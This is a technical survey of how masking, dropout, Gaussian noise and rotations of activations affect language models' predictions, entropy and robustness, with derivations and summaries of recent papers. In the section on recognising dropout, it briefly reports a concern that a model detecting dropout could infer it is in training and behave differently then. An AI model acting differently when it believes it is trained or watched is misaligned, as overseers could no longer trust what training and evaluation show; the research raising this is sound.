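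Researchers originally used dropout in training to stop networks from relying too heavily on a few connections. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, note that many recent language models are trained without it. For those models, zeroed activations are as unfamiliar as a placeholder, and some models can distinguish dropout from added noise. Fornasiere and colleagues applied dropout to one of two sentences in a prompt, at every layer, and asked simple questions such as which sentence was about animals. Llama 3.1 8B stayed above 95% accuracy at dropout rates up to 0.46, and Seed-OSS 36B at rates up to 0.86.

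These rates probably overstate how well the models cope with missing activations. With only two sentences to choose from, a model can infer the right answer from the intact one. The experiment also applied dropout to the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks before they joined the residual stream, so the stream still contained the undamaged embeddings of the original words. Dropout at the same rate on the stream itself would be a harsher test.

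### Hiding context from an ideal predictor

An ideal predictor gives every token its true probability given the available context. For such a predictor, hiding context cannot lower entropy on average. To prove this, let C be a cue that we may hide and Y the next token, and treat the rest of the text as fixed. With the cue visible, the ideal prediction is p(y|c). With the cue hidden, it is the average of these predictions, weighted by how often each cue value occurs:

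p(y) = Σ_c p(c) p(y|c)

Substituting this into the formula for entropy gives

H(Y) = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y) = Σ_c p(c) [ −Σ_y p(y|c) log p(y) ]

The term in brackets is the cross-entropy between the prediction with the cue and the prediction without it. Cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL divergence, so

H(Y) − Σ_c p(c) H(Y|C = c) = Σ_c p(c) KL( p(·|c) ‖ p )

The left side is the average ΔH from hiding the cue. The right side is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative because ln t ≤ t − 1. For any distributions p and q, −KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0, where the sums are over the tokens with pᵢ > 0. The average ΔH is therefore zero or positive, and it is zero only if the cue makes no difference to the prediction.

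Removing a cue can still lower the entropy in individual cases. Suppose the next word is either A or B, and a cue has value 1 with probability 0.8 and value 2 with probability 0.2. A follows with probability 0.95 when the cue is 1 and 0.5 when it is 2. Without the cue, the probability of A is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, so removing the cue when its value is 2 makes the prediction more certain.

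| Cue | How often | Entropy with cue | Entropy without cue | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | 0.8 | 0.199 | 0.405 | +0.206 |
| Value 2 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.405 | −0.288 |
| Average | | 0.297 | 0.405 | +0.108 |

Masking the cue raises average entropy from 0.297 to 0.405 nats, but when the cue is 2, masking lowers entropy from 0.693 to 0.405. A cue of 2 indicates that A and B are equally likely, and without it the predictor gives A a higher probability than B. So a fall in entropy after masking a particular word doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

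An ideal predictor's average NLL equals its average entropy, but a real model's may not. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) notes this equality in terms of code length, the number of nats or bits needed to encode the next token. In the example, hiding the cue raises both NLL and entropy by 0.108 nats. If masking raises a real model's NLL much more than its entropy, the model has become overconfident.

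### Why real models can break the rule

The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are correct without the cue, and a real model's may not be. Suppose that, with the cue hidden, a model gives A a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.86. Its entropy is 0.056 nats, which is 0.241 below the average of 0.297 for an ideal prediction with the cue visible. But B still follows 14% of the time, so the model's average NLL is 0.653 nats, which is 0.356 above the ideal prediction's. Someone who measured only entropy would conclude that hiding the cue had made the model's task easier.

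The choice of masking method matters for the same reason. An unfamiliar placeholder can disrupt the model, and a random word is itself evidence about what comes next, so neither method only removes information. If a researcher changes "A young swan is a" to "A male swan is a", a good model should confidently predict "cob", the name for a male swan, so entropy can stay low or even fall. This does not violate the inequality, because the edit replaces the cue instead of hiding it.

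The average also has to weight each cue value by how often it occurs. An experiment that masks only words that create uncertainty, such as "perhaps" or "either", could find a negative average ΔH even with an ideal predictor. Masking only rare words creates a subtler problem, because a model trained on such masks can infer from the placeholder that the missing word was rare.

Shortening the context avoids many of these problems, since the remaining text is ordinary. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, 2025) measured conditional entropy or code length with different amounts of preceding text, and in many cases it was still falling when the context reached about 10,000 characters. Claude Shannon's guessing games with human readers had suggested a plateau at around 100 characters. Scheibner's results suggest that hiding even distant context tends to make the next token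 harder to predict, which fits the rule for ideal predictors. They do not show that the same models would follow the rule if a placeholder replaced a word in the middle of the text.

### Recovering from a corrupted prompt

A model can lose much of its prompt and still give the right answer. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how this happens in small models trained from scratch and in five pretrained models. They mainly measured accuracy and the logit of the correct answer, and did not measure output entropy.

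The small models were transformers with attention but no MLPs, and they learned to continue number sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52. Garg and Beck then replaced some of the numbers. When the replacements were zeros, accuracy was 95% with a tenth of the numbers corrupted, 67% with three-tenths and 23% with half. Garg and Beck call the recovery spontaneous because the training sequences were all clean. However, the sequences are highly redundant, so a few intact numbers can reveal the pattern. Both models were also trained with some activations missing, at a dropout rate of 0.1, which may have helped.

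Garg and Beck tested the pretrained models Gemma 3 1B, OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B on science questions, commonsense questions and questions about a passage, with up to 500 examples of each type. They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the eligible text by deleting words, replacing them with function words such as "the", shuffling letters inside words, or inserting irrelevant sentences. They did not change the answer choices or, in the passages, the answer itself. After 50% deletion, a question about which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands became "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?"

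Accuracy fell steadily as corruption increased. Deletion and replacement lowered it the most, misspelling less, and irrelevant sentences the least. Accuracy fell most on questions about a passage. The models may have answered some multiple-choice questions correctly from prior knowledge rather than by recovering the missing words, since a model can sometimes pick an answer such as "dry palms" from the choices alone.

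#### Two phases of repair

Garg and Beck used activation patching to find where in the network recovery takes place. They ran a model on the corrupted prompt, replaced its activations at some positions with those from the clean run, and measured how much the correct answer's logit changed. The method requires both prompts to be the same length, so in the pretrained models they patched only the replacement and misspelling runs.

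In the first layer of the larger, ten-layer number model, patching a corrupted position changed the logit about 20 times as much as patching a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching clean positions had the larger effect, and near the last layer almost all of the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The pretrained models followed the same pattern, but the depth of the switch varied by task. Garg and Beck describe this as a two-phase process, in which repair starts at the corrupted positions and its effects then build up elsewhere in the residual stream.

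Part of this pattern follows from how transformers work. Before the first layer, the clean positions hold identical vectors in both runs, so patching them would change nothing. After the last layer, only the final position affects the next token. Any difference between two prompts therefore has to move from the changed positions to the final one, whether or not the model repairs anything. How early the switch happens is more informative. Replacing all eight attention heads in any one layer with uniform attention barely changed average accuracy, so no single layer's attention pattern seems essential.

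Garg and Beck also compared successful and failed runs. In the larger number model, the final-position vectors of successful runs kept a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with their clean versions, while those of failed runs dropped to about 0.40 by the last layer. When Garg and Beck moved a clean vector step by step towards its corrupted version, the logit departed further from a straight-line prediction in failed runs than in successful ones. The departure was about twice as large a quarter of the way along and about four times as large at the end. If the response were linear, a larger displacement alone would keep that ratio constant, so the result suggests that the failed runs had entered a region where small changes have less predictable effects.

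Fine-tuning on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted made the number model more robust. Its accuracy now fell to 50% at 90% corruption, compared with 40% corruption before fine-tuning. Accuracy on clean sequences fell only slightly, from 99.9% to 99.7%, but fine-tuning with 90% corruption cut it to 60%.

#### Predicting failure from the first block

Garg and Beck trained a linear classifier to predict whether a pretrained model would fail. Its only input was the final-position vector after the first transformer block. The classifier's mean ROC-AUC was 0.78, and the averages for individual models ranged from 0.749 to 0.797. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so chance is 0.5.

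Such a classifier could flag risky prompts before the model generates anything, without needing a clean version of the prompt. When it flagged the riskiest 10% of prompts, it caught between 16% and 33% of all failures, and between 58% and 77% of the flagged prompts failed. That is useful for deciding which prompts to check first, but most failures would go unflagged. The test also mixed prompts with light and heavy corruption. On the science questions, a classifier using vectors from the same depth could tell corrupted prompts from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.95, so the failure classifier may partly be measuring how badly damaged a prompt is.

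### Replacing a word in the model's own output

A model's answer becomes part of its input as it writes, so researchers can also alter the answer. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", as soon as the model produced it, and the model had to continue from the altered text. Each of 19 open-weight models, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, answered 100 factual questions, each question once with each of 101 replacements, for 191,900 trials in total.

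Cetoli recorded entropy and surprisal, which is the NLL of the token that the model produced, over the eight tokens after each replacement. He then subtracted each measure's average over the model's full, unaltered answer to the same question. Both measures rose for all 19 models. The increases were smallest for Gemma 4 26B-A4B (0.16 nats for entropy and 0.06 for surprisal) and largest for gpt-oss-20B (0.92 and 0.54 nats). The models always produced their most probable token, so surprisal here reflects the probability they assigned to that token, not how well they predicted a fixed text.

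These are among the few published results on output entropy after a perturbation, but they are not matched values of ΔH. The untouched answer usually contains different words from the altered one, and predictions just after "the" may be easier or harder than average even without tampering. Earlier replacements also stay in the text, so later measurements include their effects. Cetoli acknowledges that a more thorough test would continue the original answer for eight tokens from each replacement. He also calculated entropy from only the 20 most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, which caps it at 3.00 nats and may understate the rise.

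Three of the 19 models, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, Qwen3.6 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, also judged all the answers by majority vote. Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of answers became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, although 12% to 48% still contained the correct answer. Between 1% and 46% remarked on a strange word. Fewer than 0.1% of answers overall, and at most 1.3% for any model, stated that someone or something had replaced a word. When asked for the capital of Australia, with "canoe" in place of "the", Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra" before correcting itself to "Canberra". In other answers, models blamed a typo or apologised for a mistake they had not made.

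A larger rise in entropy did not mean that a model was more likely to comment on the odd word. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B, commented in 13% of its answers, and Mistral-Small-24B commented in only 3% despite a rise of 0.70 nats. The five models that commented most often, in 33% to 46% of answers, all had moderate rises of 0.31 to 0.39 nats.

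## Adding noise to embeddings and activations

Adding noise to a vector makes every entry less accurate without removing any. Unlike masking, it needs no placeholder, so its effect depends mainly on the noise's direction and its size relative to the vector. Researchers usually draw the noise from a zero-mean Gaussian distribution.

### Scaling noise to the vector

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified Looped Transformer*, replace a vector v with

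v + ρ · RMS(v) · z

where z is a vector of independent draws from a standard Gaussian and ρ sets the strength. RMS(v) is the root-mean-square size of the entries, √(Σ vⱼ² / d) for a vector with d entries. The vector (2, −1, 4, 3) has an RMS of 2.74, so at ρ = 0.1 the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of 0.27. Li and colleagues compute the RMS separately for each token, so longer vectors get proportionally more noise.

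The strength ρ is roughly the length of the noise divided by the length of the vector. When the vector has many entries, random noise is almost perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, adding the noise therefore multiplies the vector's length by √(1 + ρ²) and turns it by an angle whose tangent is ρ. This angle is about 27 degrees at ρ = 0.5 and 45 degrees at ρ = 1, which is the same as for dropout at a rate of 0.5.

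Noise with a fixed standard deviation σ does not allow fair comparisons between models, because the size of a model's vectors is partly arbitrary. Suppose someone doubles every vector that enters the residual stream, both embeddings and layer outputs, without changing the output matrix. The predictions stay the same because each layer normalises its input. But noise with the same σ is now half as large relative to the vectors, so the model looks more robust.

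Fornasiere and colleagues added unscaled noise to the attention and MLP outputs of eight models and recorded the highest σ at which each model still answered at least 95% of simple questions correctly. These limits ranged from 0.004 for Mistral Small 24B to 0.27 for Seed-OSS 36B, a factor of nearly 70. The change made by dropout scales with the vector's magnitude, and the corresponding limits were relative changes of between 0.9 and 2.5, a factor of less than 3. Mistral Small tolerated slightly more dropout than Qwen3 14B but 25 times less noise. Most of the spread in σ therefore probably reflects differences in vector magnitude rather than robustness.

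Scaling by RMS also has a weakness, since a few very large entries can dominate the average. If one entry in a thousand is 100 and the rest are 1, the RMS is 3.3. Noise at ρ = 0.1 then has a standard deviation of 0.33, which is a third of a typical entry but negligible relative to the largest.

### From logits to entropy

Suppose that noise somewhere in the model adds a small amount δᵢ to the logit of each token i. The softmax then changes the token's probability by

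dpᵢ = pᵢ(δᵢ − δ̄)

where δ̄ = Σ pⱼδⱼ is the average change, weighted by probability. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than this average. Differentiating the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, gives

dH = −Σ dpᵢ log pᵢ − Σ dpᵢ

The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Substituting for dpᵢ in the first sum gives

dH = −Σ pᵢ(δᵢ − δ̄) log pᵢ = −Cov(log p, δ)

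with the covariance taken under p. Entropy falls when a perturbation mainly raises the logits of tokens that are already probable, and it rises when the perturbation favours improbable ones. In the swan example, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, adding 0.1 to the logit of "cygnet" lowers entropy by 0.7 × 0.3 × 1.946 × 0.1, or 0.041 nats. Recomputing the whole distribution gives the same answer to three decimal places.

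Zero-mean noise is as likely to raise a logit as to lower it, so this covariance averages out to zero. The average ΔH then depends on the second-order term. The first derivative of H with respect to logit i is −pᵢ(log pᵢ + H). If the noise is independent across tokens and has standard deviation s, differentiating again, summing over tokens and multiplying by s²/2 gives

average ΔH ≈ s² [ Σ pᵢ²(log pᵢ + H) − ½(1 − Σ pᵢ²) ]

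The sign depends on the shape of the clean distribution, as three examples with s = 0.5 show.

| Clean distribution | Clean entropy (nats) | Average ΔH (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | −0.094 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.940 | +0.001 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | +0.025 |

A uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy, so any change to it lowers entropy. In a peaked distribution, raising a less likely token's logit adds more probability to that token than lowering the logit by the same amount removes, so random noise tends to raise entropy. The swan distribution happens to be near the point where these two effects cancel.

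Noise can change the entropy in individual runs even when the average change is near zero. For the swan distribution at s = 0.5, ΔH in a single run is typically about 0.24 nats above or below zero, which the mean of |ΔH| would show. Averaging the distributions before computing entropy, rather than averaging the entropies, can also hide the effect. In the uniform example, the four tokens gain and lose probability equally often, so the distribution averaged over many seeds stays uniform even though entropy falls in every run.

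The formula assumes small, independent changes to the logits. But noise in a hidden vector usually shifts the logits of related tokens together, because their rows in the output matrix are similar. If the logits of "cygnet" and "duck" always rose and fell by the same amount, noise would not change their probabilities relative to each other, and the average ΔH would differ from the formula's value.

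### Noise at the last layer

Noise in the final residual stream has a second effect, because the model normalises that vector before computing the logits. Let h be the clean vector. The noisy vector is h + ρ · RMS(h) · z, and its RMS is about √(1 + ρ²) times that of h. Dividing by this larger RMS gives

[ h / RMS(h) + ρz ] / √(1 + ρ²)

The first term is the usual normalised vector divided by √(1 + ρ²). The logits from the original signal are divided by the same factor, just as they would be at a temperature of T = √(1 + ρ²). The second term adds random changes to the logits. The next table omits these changes and shows only the effect of shrinkage on the swan distribution.

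| ρ | Angle | Equivalent temperature | Probability of "cygnet" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 0.70 | 0.940 |
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.005 | 0.70 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.118 | 0.66 | 1.023 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.414 | 0.57 | 1.157 |
| 2 | 63° | 2.236 | 0.44 | 1.298 |

The covariance formula explains the first few rows. When ρ is small, the shrinkage changes each logit by −ρ²/2 times its value. Logits equal log-probabilities up to a constant, so

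ΔH ≈ (ρ²/2) · Var(log p)

Shrinkage never lowers entropy, because a variance cannot be negative. For the swan distribution, the variance is 0.795, so shrinkage raises entropy by 0.004 nats at ρ = 0.1. The random term also grows with ρ² when ρ is small, so doubling a small ρ should roughly quadruple the average ΔH.

The random term can counteract the shrinkage. It gives each token's logit a standard deviation of ρ‖wᵢ‖ / √(1 + ρ²), where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the token's row in the output matrix, including any learned scaling in the normalisation. If this standard deviation were 0.5 at ρ = 1, and the changes were independent across tokens, the average entropy would fall by 0.04 nats under the second-order formula, from 1.157 to about 1.12. Long rows would produce noise too strong for this formula, which holds only for small changes.

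The derivation requires a vector with many entries, so that the noise is nearly perpendicular to the signal. It also assumes that the model normalises by RMS, adds no learned offset and applies no further nonlinear step before the softmax. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean and adds an offset, and the noise does not shrink the offset's contribution to the logits. If a researcher adds the noise after normalisation, the signal keeps its full size and the noise contributes only the random term. In some models, "entropy neurons" also seem to adjust confidence through the normalisation step, by changing the final vector's length with little direct effect on which token ranks first.

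### Activation plateaus

No later layer can correct noise added at the end of a model, but noise added near the start passes through all the remaining layers, which may suppress it or make it worse. Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research tested this on the smallest GPT-2 in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). He ran ten-token passages of web text through the model and changed the residual stream vector at the last position, just after the first layer. In one version, he kept the vector's length fixed and rotated it by up to 180 degrees towards a random target.

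The KL divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a large turn equivalent to noise with a ρ of about 0.84. When Heimersheim started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the divergence rose immediately. He calls the flat region around a real activation a plateau.

Heimersheim proposes error correction as the explanation. A model may represent many more features than its vectors have entries by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Each active feature then interferes slightly with others, and the model needs some way to suppress this interference. On this account, a real activation might contain about 100 active features out of some 20,000. A random change would add a little to thousands of features, but not enough to push any of them past the threshold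 for affecting the output.

The experiment is consistent with this account but doesn't establish it. A random vector is already unlike anything the model produces, so GPT-2 may behave erratically there even if it has no dedicated correction mechanism. Heimersheim himself raises this possibility.

If the output distribution barely changes within a plateau, ΔH should stay near zero over that range of noise strengths and then change quickly, instead of growing smoothly with ρ². Two models whose plateaus end at 30 and 50 degrees would look equally robust in a test at 20 degrees but very different in a test at 40 degrees.

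### Sensitive directions

Heimersheim also found that the output changed sooner when he moved an activation towards another real activation than towards a random vector. Daniel Lee (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, identified a flaw in using this comparison as evidence that the model is especially sensitive to directions that carry meaning. The direction from one activation to another is the target minus the original, so moving along it also erases part of the original, which may do more damage than adding something new.

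Lee, with advice from Heimersheim, removed this component by using the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction. He then perturbed the residual stream at layer 6 of the same GPT-2, across about 2 million tokens. The average KL divergence was nearly the same whether the two vectors were real activations or random vectors with matching covariance. Heimersheim has since noted in his own report that he is less confident in the earlier result. Lee's averages could still hide differences in the shape of individual curves, such as where each plateau ends.

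The difference was larger between covariance-matched noise and isotropic noise, which has the same strength in every direction. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and matched noise is concentrated along those directions. It changed GPT-2's output much more than isotropic noise of the same length. The noise in the RMS formula is isotropic, so a model that withstands it may still be sensitive to equally large changes that resemble the natural variation in its activations.

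The choice of baseline had already misled researchers studying sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate features and then reconstruct the activations with some error. The reconstruction errors had looked unusually harmful compared with isotropic noise of the same size. Compared with covariance-matched noise, they were about as harmful as expected at layer 6, although the result varied between layers.

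Models may still be more sensitive to some directions than to others. Later preliminary tests used the difference between a model's average activations on matched English and Mandarin prompts as a direction. Moving Gemma 2 9B's activations along this direction changed its late layers at much smaller angles than moving them in random directions did. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B behaved similarly. Isotropic noise rarely has a large component along any one such direction.

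### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied what happens between two activations, whereas a plateau describes what happens around one. They took activations A and B from two prompts, after the first layer and at the last position, and replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each value, they measured how far the final-layer activation had moved from its clean value.

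For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output of Qwen2 0.5B barely changed at first, then changed abruptly, then barely changed again. The gap between the logits of the top two predictions followed a similar curve. For endings with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains large stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region.

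Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training, while untrained models gave an almost straight line. This could mean that the boundaries sharpen, that more regions form, or both. In a two-dimensional map of OLMo 7B's activations, the boundaries sharpened during training, which supports the first explanation, at least in that example. They report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma.

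These experiments measured distances between activations, so they do not give ΔH. Suppose that, at a boundary in the swan example, the output moves in a straight line from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), switching the prediction from "cygnet" to "duck". Entropy starts at 0.940 nats, rises to 1.194 halfway and returns to 0.940. A perturbation that moves the model well into a neighbouring region could therefore produce a wrong answer with no lasting rise in entropy. If the boundary is sharp, testing only a few widely spaced perturbation strengths is also more likely to miss the high-entropy outputs in between.

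### Training with a stability margin

Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, tried to make models less sensitive to noise by adding a penalty during training. They treat each token's embedding as an attention-weighted average of vectors from earlier tokens, plus random noise. The attention weights depend on the embedding itself, so it appears on both sides of the equation. In one dimension, the derivative of the noise with respect to the embedding is

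m = 1 − a · Var

where Var is the attention-weighted variance of the earlier tokens' values and a is the product of the query and key weights. Agarwal and colleagues call m the margin. With a = 0.2 and a variance of 1, m is 0.8, and a small change in the noise changes the embedding by 1/0.8, or 1.25 times as much. With a variance of 4.5, m is 0.1 and the factor is 10. At m = 0 the factor becomes infinite.

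The penalty is −log|m|, which rises from 0.22 at m = 0.8 to 2.30 at m = 0.1 and grows without limit as m approaches zero. For real embeddings, which have many dimensions, a matrix determinant replaces m. The "support tokens" of the title are the positions with the smallest margins, named by analogy with the few data points that determine the boundary of a support vector machine. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the top five positions carried about 96% of a normalised measure of the trained penalty's pressure, compared with 12% for a randomly initialised version.

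Agarwal and colleagues trained pairs of small GPT models, one with the penalty and one without, each with about 27.5 million transformer parameters. They then perturbed the embeddings in two ways. Unstructured noise changed every entry independently, with standard deviation σ. Structured drift moved all tokens along one shared random direction, each by a different random amount with standard deviation σ. The table gives median perplexity (e raised to the mean NLL) on WikiText-103 as a multiple of clean perplexity.

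| Perturbation | σ | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.05 | 51 | 56 |
| Noise | 0.10 | 311 | 117 |
| Noise | 0.25 | 776 | 365 |
| Drift | 1.5 | 59 | 51 |
| Drift | 6.0 | 419 | 273 |

The penalty barely raised final perplexity on clean text, from 15.53 to 15.57. Under strong noise, it more than halved the damage. On a second dataset of simple books, it cut the multiple at σ = 0.25 from 413 to 131. But at σ = 0.05 it gave no clear benefit on either dataset. Of the penalty weights that Agarwal and colleagues tried, the lowest gave the best results under noise.

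The σ values for noise and drift are on different scales, but the two perturbations can move embeddings by similar distances. Each embedding has 384 entries, so noise with σ = 0.25 moves it by about 0.25 × √384, or 4.9. Drift with σ = 6 moves each token's embedding by about 4.8 on average, but it did less damage. One possible reason is that the random amount of drift for each token is often close to zero, so some tokens change very little.

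Both models were fragile, since even the smallest noise tested raised perplexity about fiftyfold. The strongest noise raised the unpenalised model's perplexity to roughly 12,000. A uniform distribution over its 8,192-token vocabulary would give a perplexity of 8,192, so the model's predictions cannot have been uniform, as was also the case for GPT-2 under attack.

The comparison is less certain because the noise had a fixed σ. If the penalty led the model to learn larger embeddings, the same noise would be weaker relative to them. Repeating the test at equal ρ would settle this. Agarwal and colleagues also trained only one model for each setting, so their confidence intervals reflect variation between samples of text, not between training runs. They computed the margin in a single extra attention layer applied to the embeddings, not in the model's own twelve layers. The results support the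 penalty as a training method more strongly than they support the theory of how attention becomes unstable.

### Noise in looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same few layers repeatedly, so any noise that the layers amplify can grow with each pass. Li and colleagues compared two ways of feeding the output of one pass into the next. The standard method uses the output directly. Theirs mixes the current input xₖ with the new output hₖ₊₁:

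xₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηₖ)xₖ + ηₖhₖ₊₁, with ηₖ = 1/(K − k)

Here K is the number of passes and k counts up from zero. With eight passes, the new output gets a weight of 1/8 after the first pass, 1/7 after the second, and 1 after the last.

Mixing limits how fast an early error can grow. If each pass enlarges the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most L, direct feedback can enlarge it by up to L^K over K passes. With mixing, each step multiplies it by at most 1 − ηₖ + ηₖL. For L = 1.5 and K = 8, the limits are 25.6 with direct feedback and 3.3 with mixing. A real model may amplify noise much less than these worst cases.

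Li and colleagues trained one model with direct feedback and one with mixing, each with three shared layers, eight passes and 278 million parameters, on the same 6.88 billion tokens. They then added RMS-scaled noise at every pass. With ρ = 0.5 and the noise applied to the output of each pass, NLL on the Pile, a varied collection of text, rose by 2.86 nats per token with direct feedback and by 0.61 with mixing. Perplexity rose from about 11 to about 190 with direct feedback and to about 20 with mixing.

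Part of this advantage comes from the mixing rule itself, which passes noise in the first output to the next pass at one-eighth strength, while direct feedback passes it at full strength. Li and colleagues also added noise after the mixing step, so the rule did not dilute it before the next pass. The mixed model still did better overall, but by less. This second test is more informative about whether the layers themselves handle noise better.

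The two models also show why scaling the noise matters. By the eighth pass, the average output vector was 5.08 times as large as after the first pass in the standard model, which uses direct feedback, but only 0.65 times as large in the mixed model. A fixed σ would have made the noise relatively weaker in the standard model's later passes. In a separate test, Li and colleagues added noise to the initial embeddings and measured how far the final vector moved before normalisation. It moved less in the mixed model, but the standard model's larger vectors could account for some of that difference.

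### Recognising dropout and noise

Two perturbations of similar size can have different effects on a model. Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether models can report which one they received. As in their comprehension test, they perturbed a target sentence but not the question that followed. The eight models had 8 to 36 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen and Seed families.

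In the first test, a model read two sentences and had to say which one was perturbed, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Once the dropout or noise was strong enough, every model reached around 80% or more, and most reached 100%. At the same strengths, the models could still say which sentence was about, for example, animals, so they were not simply choosing the perturbed sentence whatever the question. They also did not seem to be picking the less probable sentence, since perturbing the second sentence raised its log-likelihood in most models.

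In a second test, models had to say whether a single sentence had been perturbed. No model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time when the sentence was intact. At the highest perturbation strengths that left comprehension largely unharmed, most models said "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 96% for noise. OLMo 3.1 32B rarely said "yes", although it could tell which of two sentences had been perturbed.

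Naming the perturbation was much harder. Qwen3 32B strongly preferred the answer "dropout". As the perturbations grew stronger, its accuracy rose from 95.8% to 99.0% on dropout, but only from 4.4% to 14.5% on noise. With the labels "masking" and "jitter", it had little initial preference, and its accuracy on noise reached 86.7%. Qwen3.8 27B also improved on both perturbations as they grew stronger, but the other six models did not.

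Dropout might push a model towards the first of any two labels, and noise towards the second. To rule this out, Fornasiere and colleagues gave the two Qwen models 50 pairs of control labels, such as "X" and "Y" or "vanilla" and "chocolate", while still applying dropout or noise. None of the pairs produced the same double improvement. One pair was "rotation" and "permutation", but the experiment did not rotate or permute any activations.

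With labelled examples in the prompt, most of the models learned to tell the two perturbations apart. The two Qwen models learned less well when the examples had the labels swapped, which again suggests that they connect the perturbations with the right words. Fornasiere and colleagues do not know how this connection arises, since the models' documentation does not mention training with either perturbation. They point out that a model that can recognise dropout might take it as a sign that it is being trained and behave differently during training.

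In entropy experiments, a model's response to noise can include information about the noise itself. Fornasiere and colleagues plot the entropy of the answer distribution to check whether either perturbation spreads probability over all tokens. But they measure the entropy of a choice between two labels, after an unperturbed question. This entropy can be low because the model has detected the noise, even if the same noise makes the next word of the perturbed sentence much harder to predict.

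## Rotating and permuting the coordinates of activations

Adding noise to an activation vector usually lengthens it and changes its direction. Rotation changes only the direction, so it is a cleaner test of how much a model's predictions depend on the direction of its activations. Permuting a vector's coordinates (reordering its entries, not the input tokens) also preserves its length. There are few direct measurements of output entropy after either change, so claims about entropy are based mainly on derivation.

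### Length-preserving maps

A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector x by Q preserves its length, because the squared length of Qx is xᵀQᵀQx = xᵀx. Orthogonal matrices include reflections as well as rotations, but papers on language models often call them all rotations.

A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so it is also orthogonal. Swapping the two halves of (2, −1, 4, 3) gives (4, 3, 2, −1). Both vectors have length √30, and the cosine of the angle between them is 10/30, so the swap turns the vector by about 71 degrees.

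To turn a vector x by a chosen angle θ, let r be its length and u = x/r its direction, and pick a unit vector v perpendicular to u. The turned vector is

y = r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

For x = (3, 4, 0), v = (0, 0, 1) and θ = 30°, rotating x by θ towards v gives (2.60, 3.46, 2.50), which still has length 5. To turn x towards a target direction s, we get v by subtracting from s its component along x and rescaling the remainder to length 1.

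Here the plane of rotation contains x. If a researcher instead fixes one plane for all inputs, how far each vector turns depends on the fraction f of its squared length that lies in that plane. The cosine of the overall angle is 1 − f(1 − cos θ). A random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains about 2/4,096 of the squared length, so even a 180-degree rotation in that plane turns the vector by only 2.5 degrees. The angle to report is therefore the one between x and y.

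Some methods called rotations are not true rotations. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes Angular Steering, which sets the in-plane part of an activation to a target angle and keeps that part's length. Every input ends up with the same in-plane direction. This erases information that a true rotation would keep, and the target angle does not measure how far a given vector moved.

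### When a rotation changes nothing

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If we rotate the input to Qx and replace the weights with WQᵀ, the output is still WQᵀQx = Wx. This also works for a whole transformer if every matrix that reads from the residual stream undoes the rotation and every matrix that writes to it applies the rotation to its output. *QuaRot* (2024), which uses rotated models for 4-bit computation, calls this property computational invariance. The final logits stay the same, so ΔH is zero even when the rotation turns every activation by 90 degrees.

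All the parts must share one rotation because they add their outputs into a single stream. *ARO* (2026) states that the embeddings, all layers and the output head need the same matrix. A rotation is therefore a perturbation only when the weights do not match it. To check the code, a researcher can run the matched version first, where any ΔH beyond rounding error points to a mistake.

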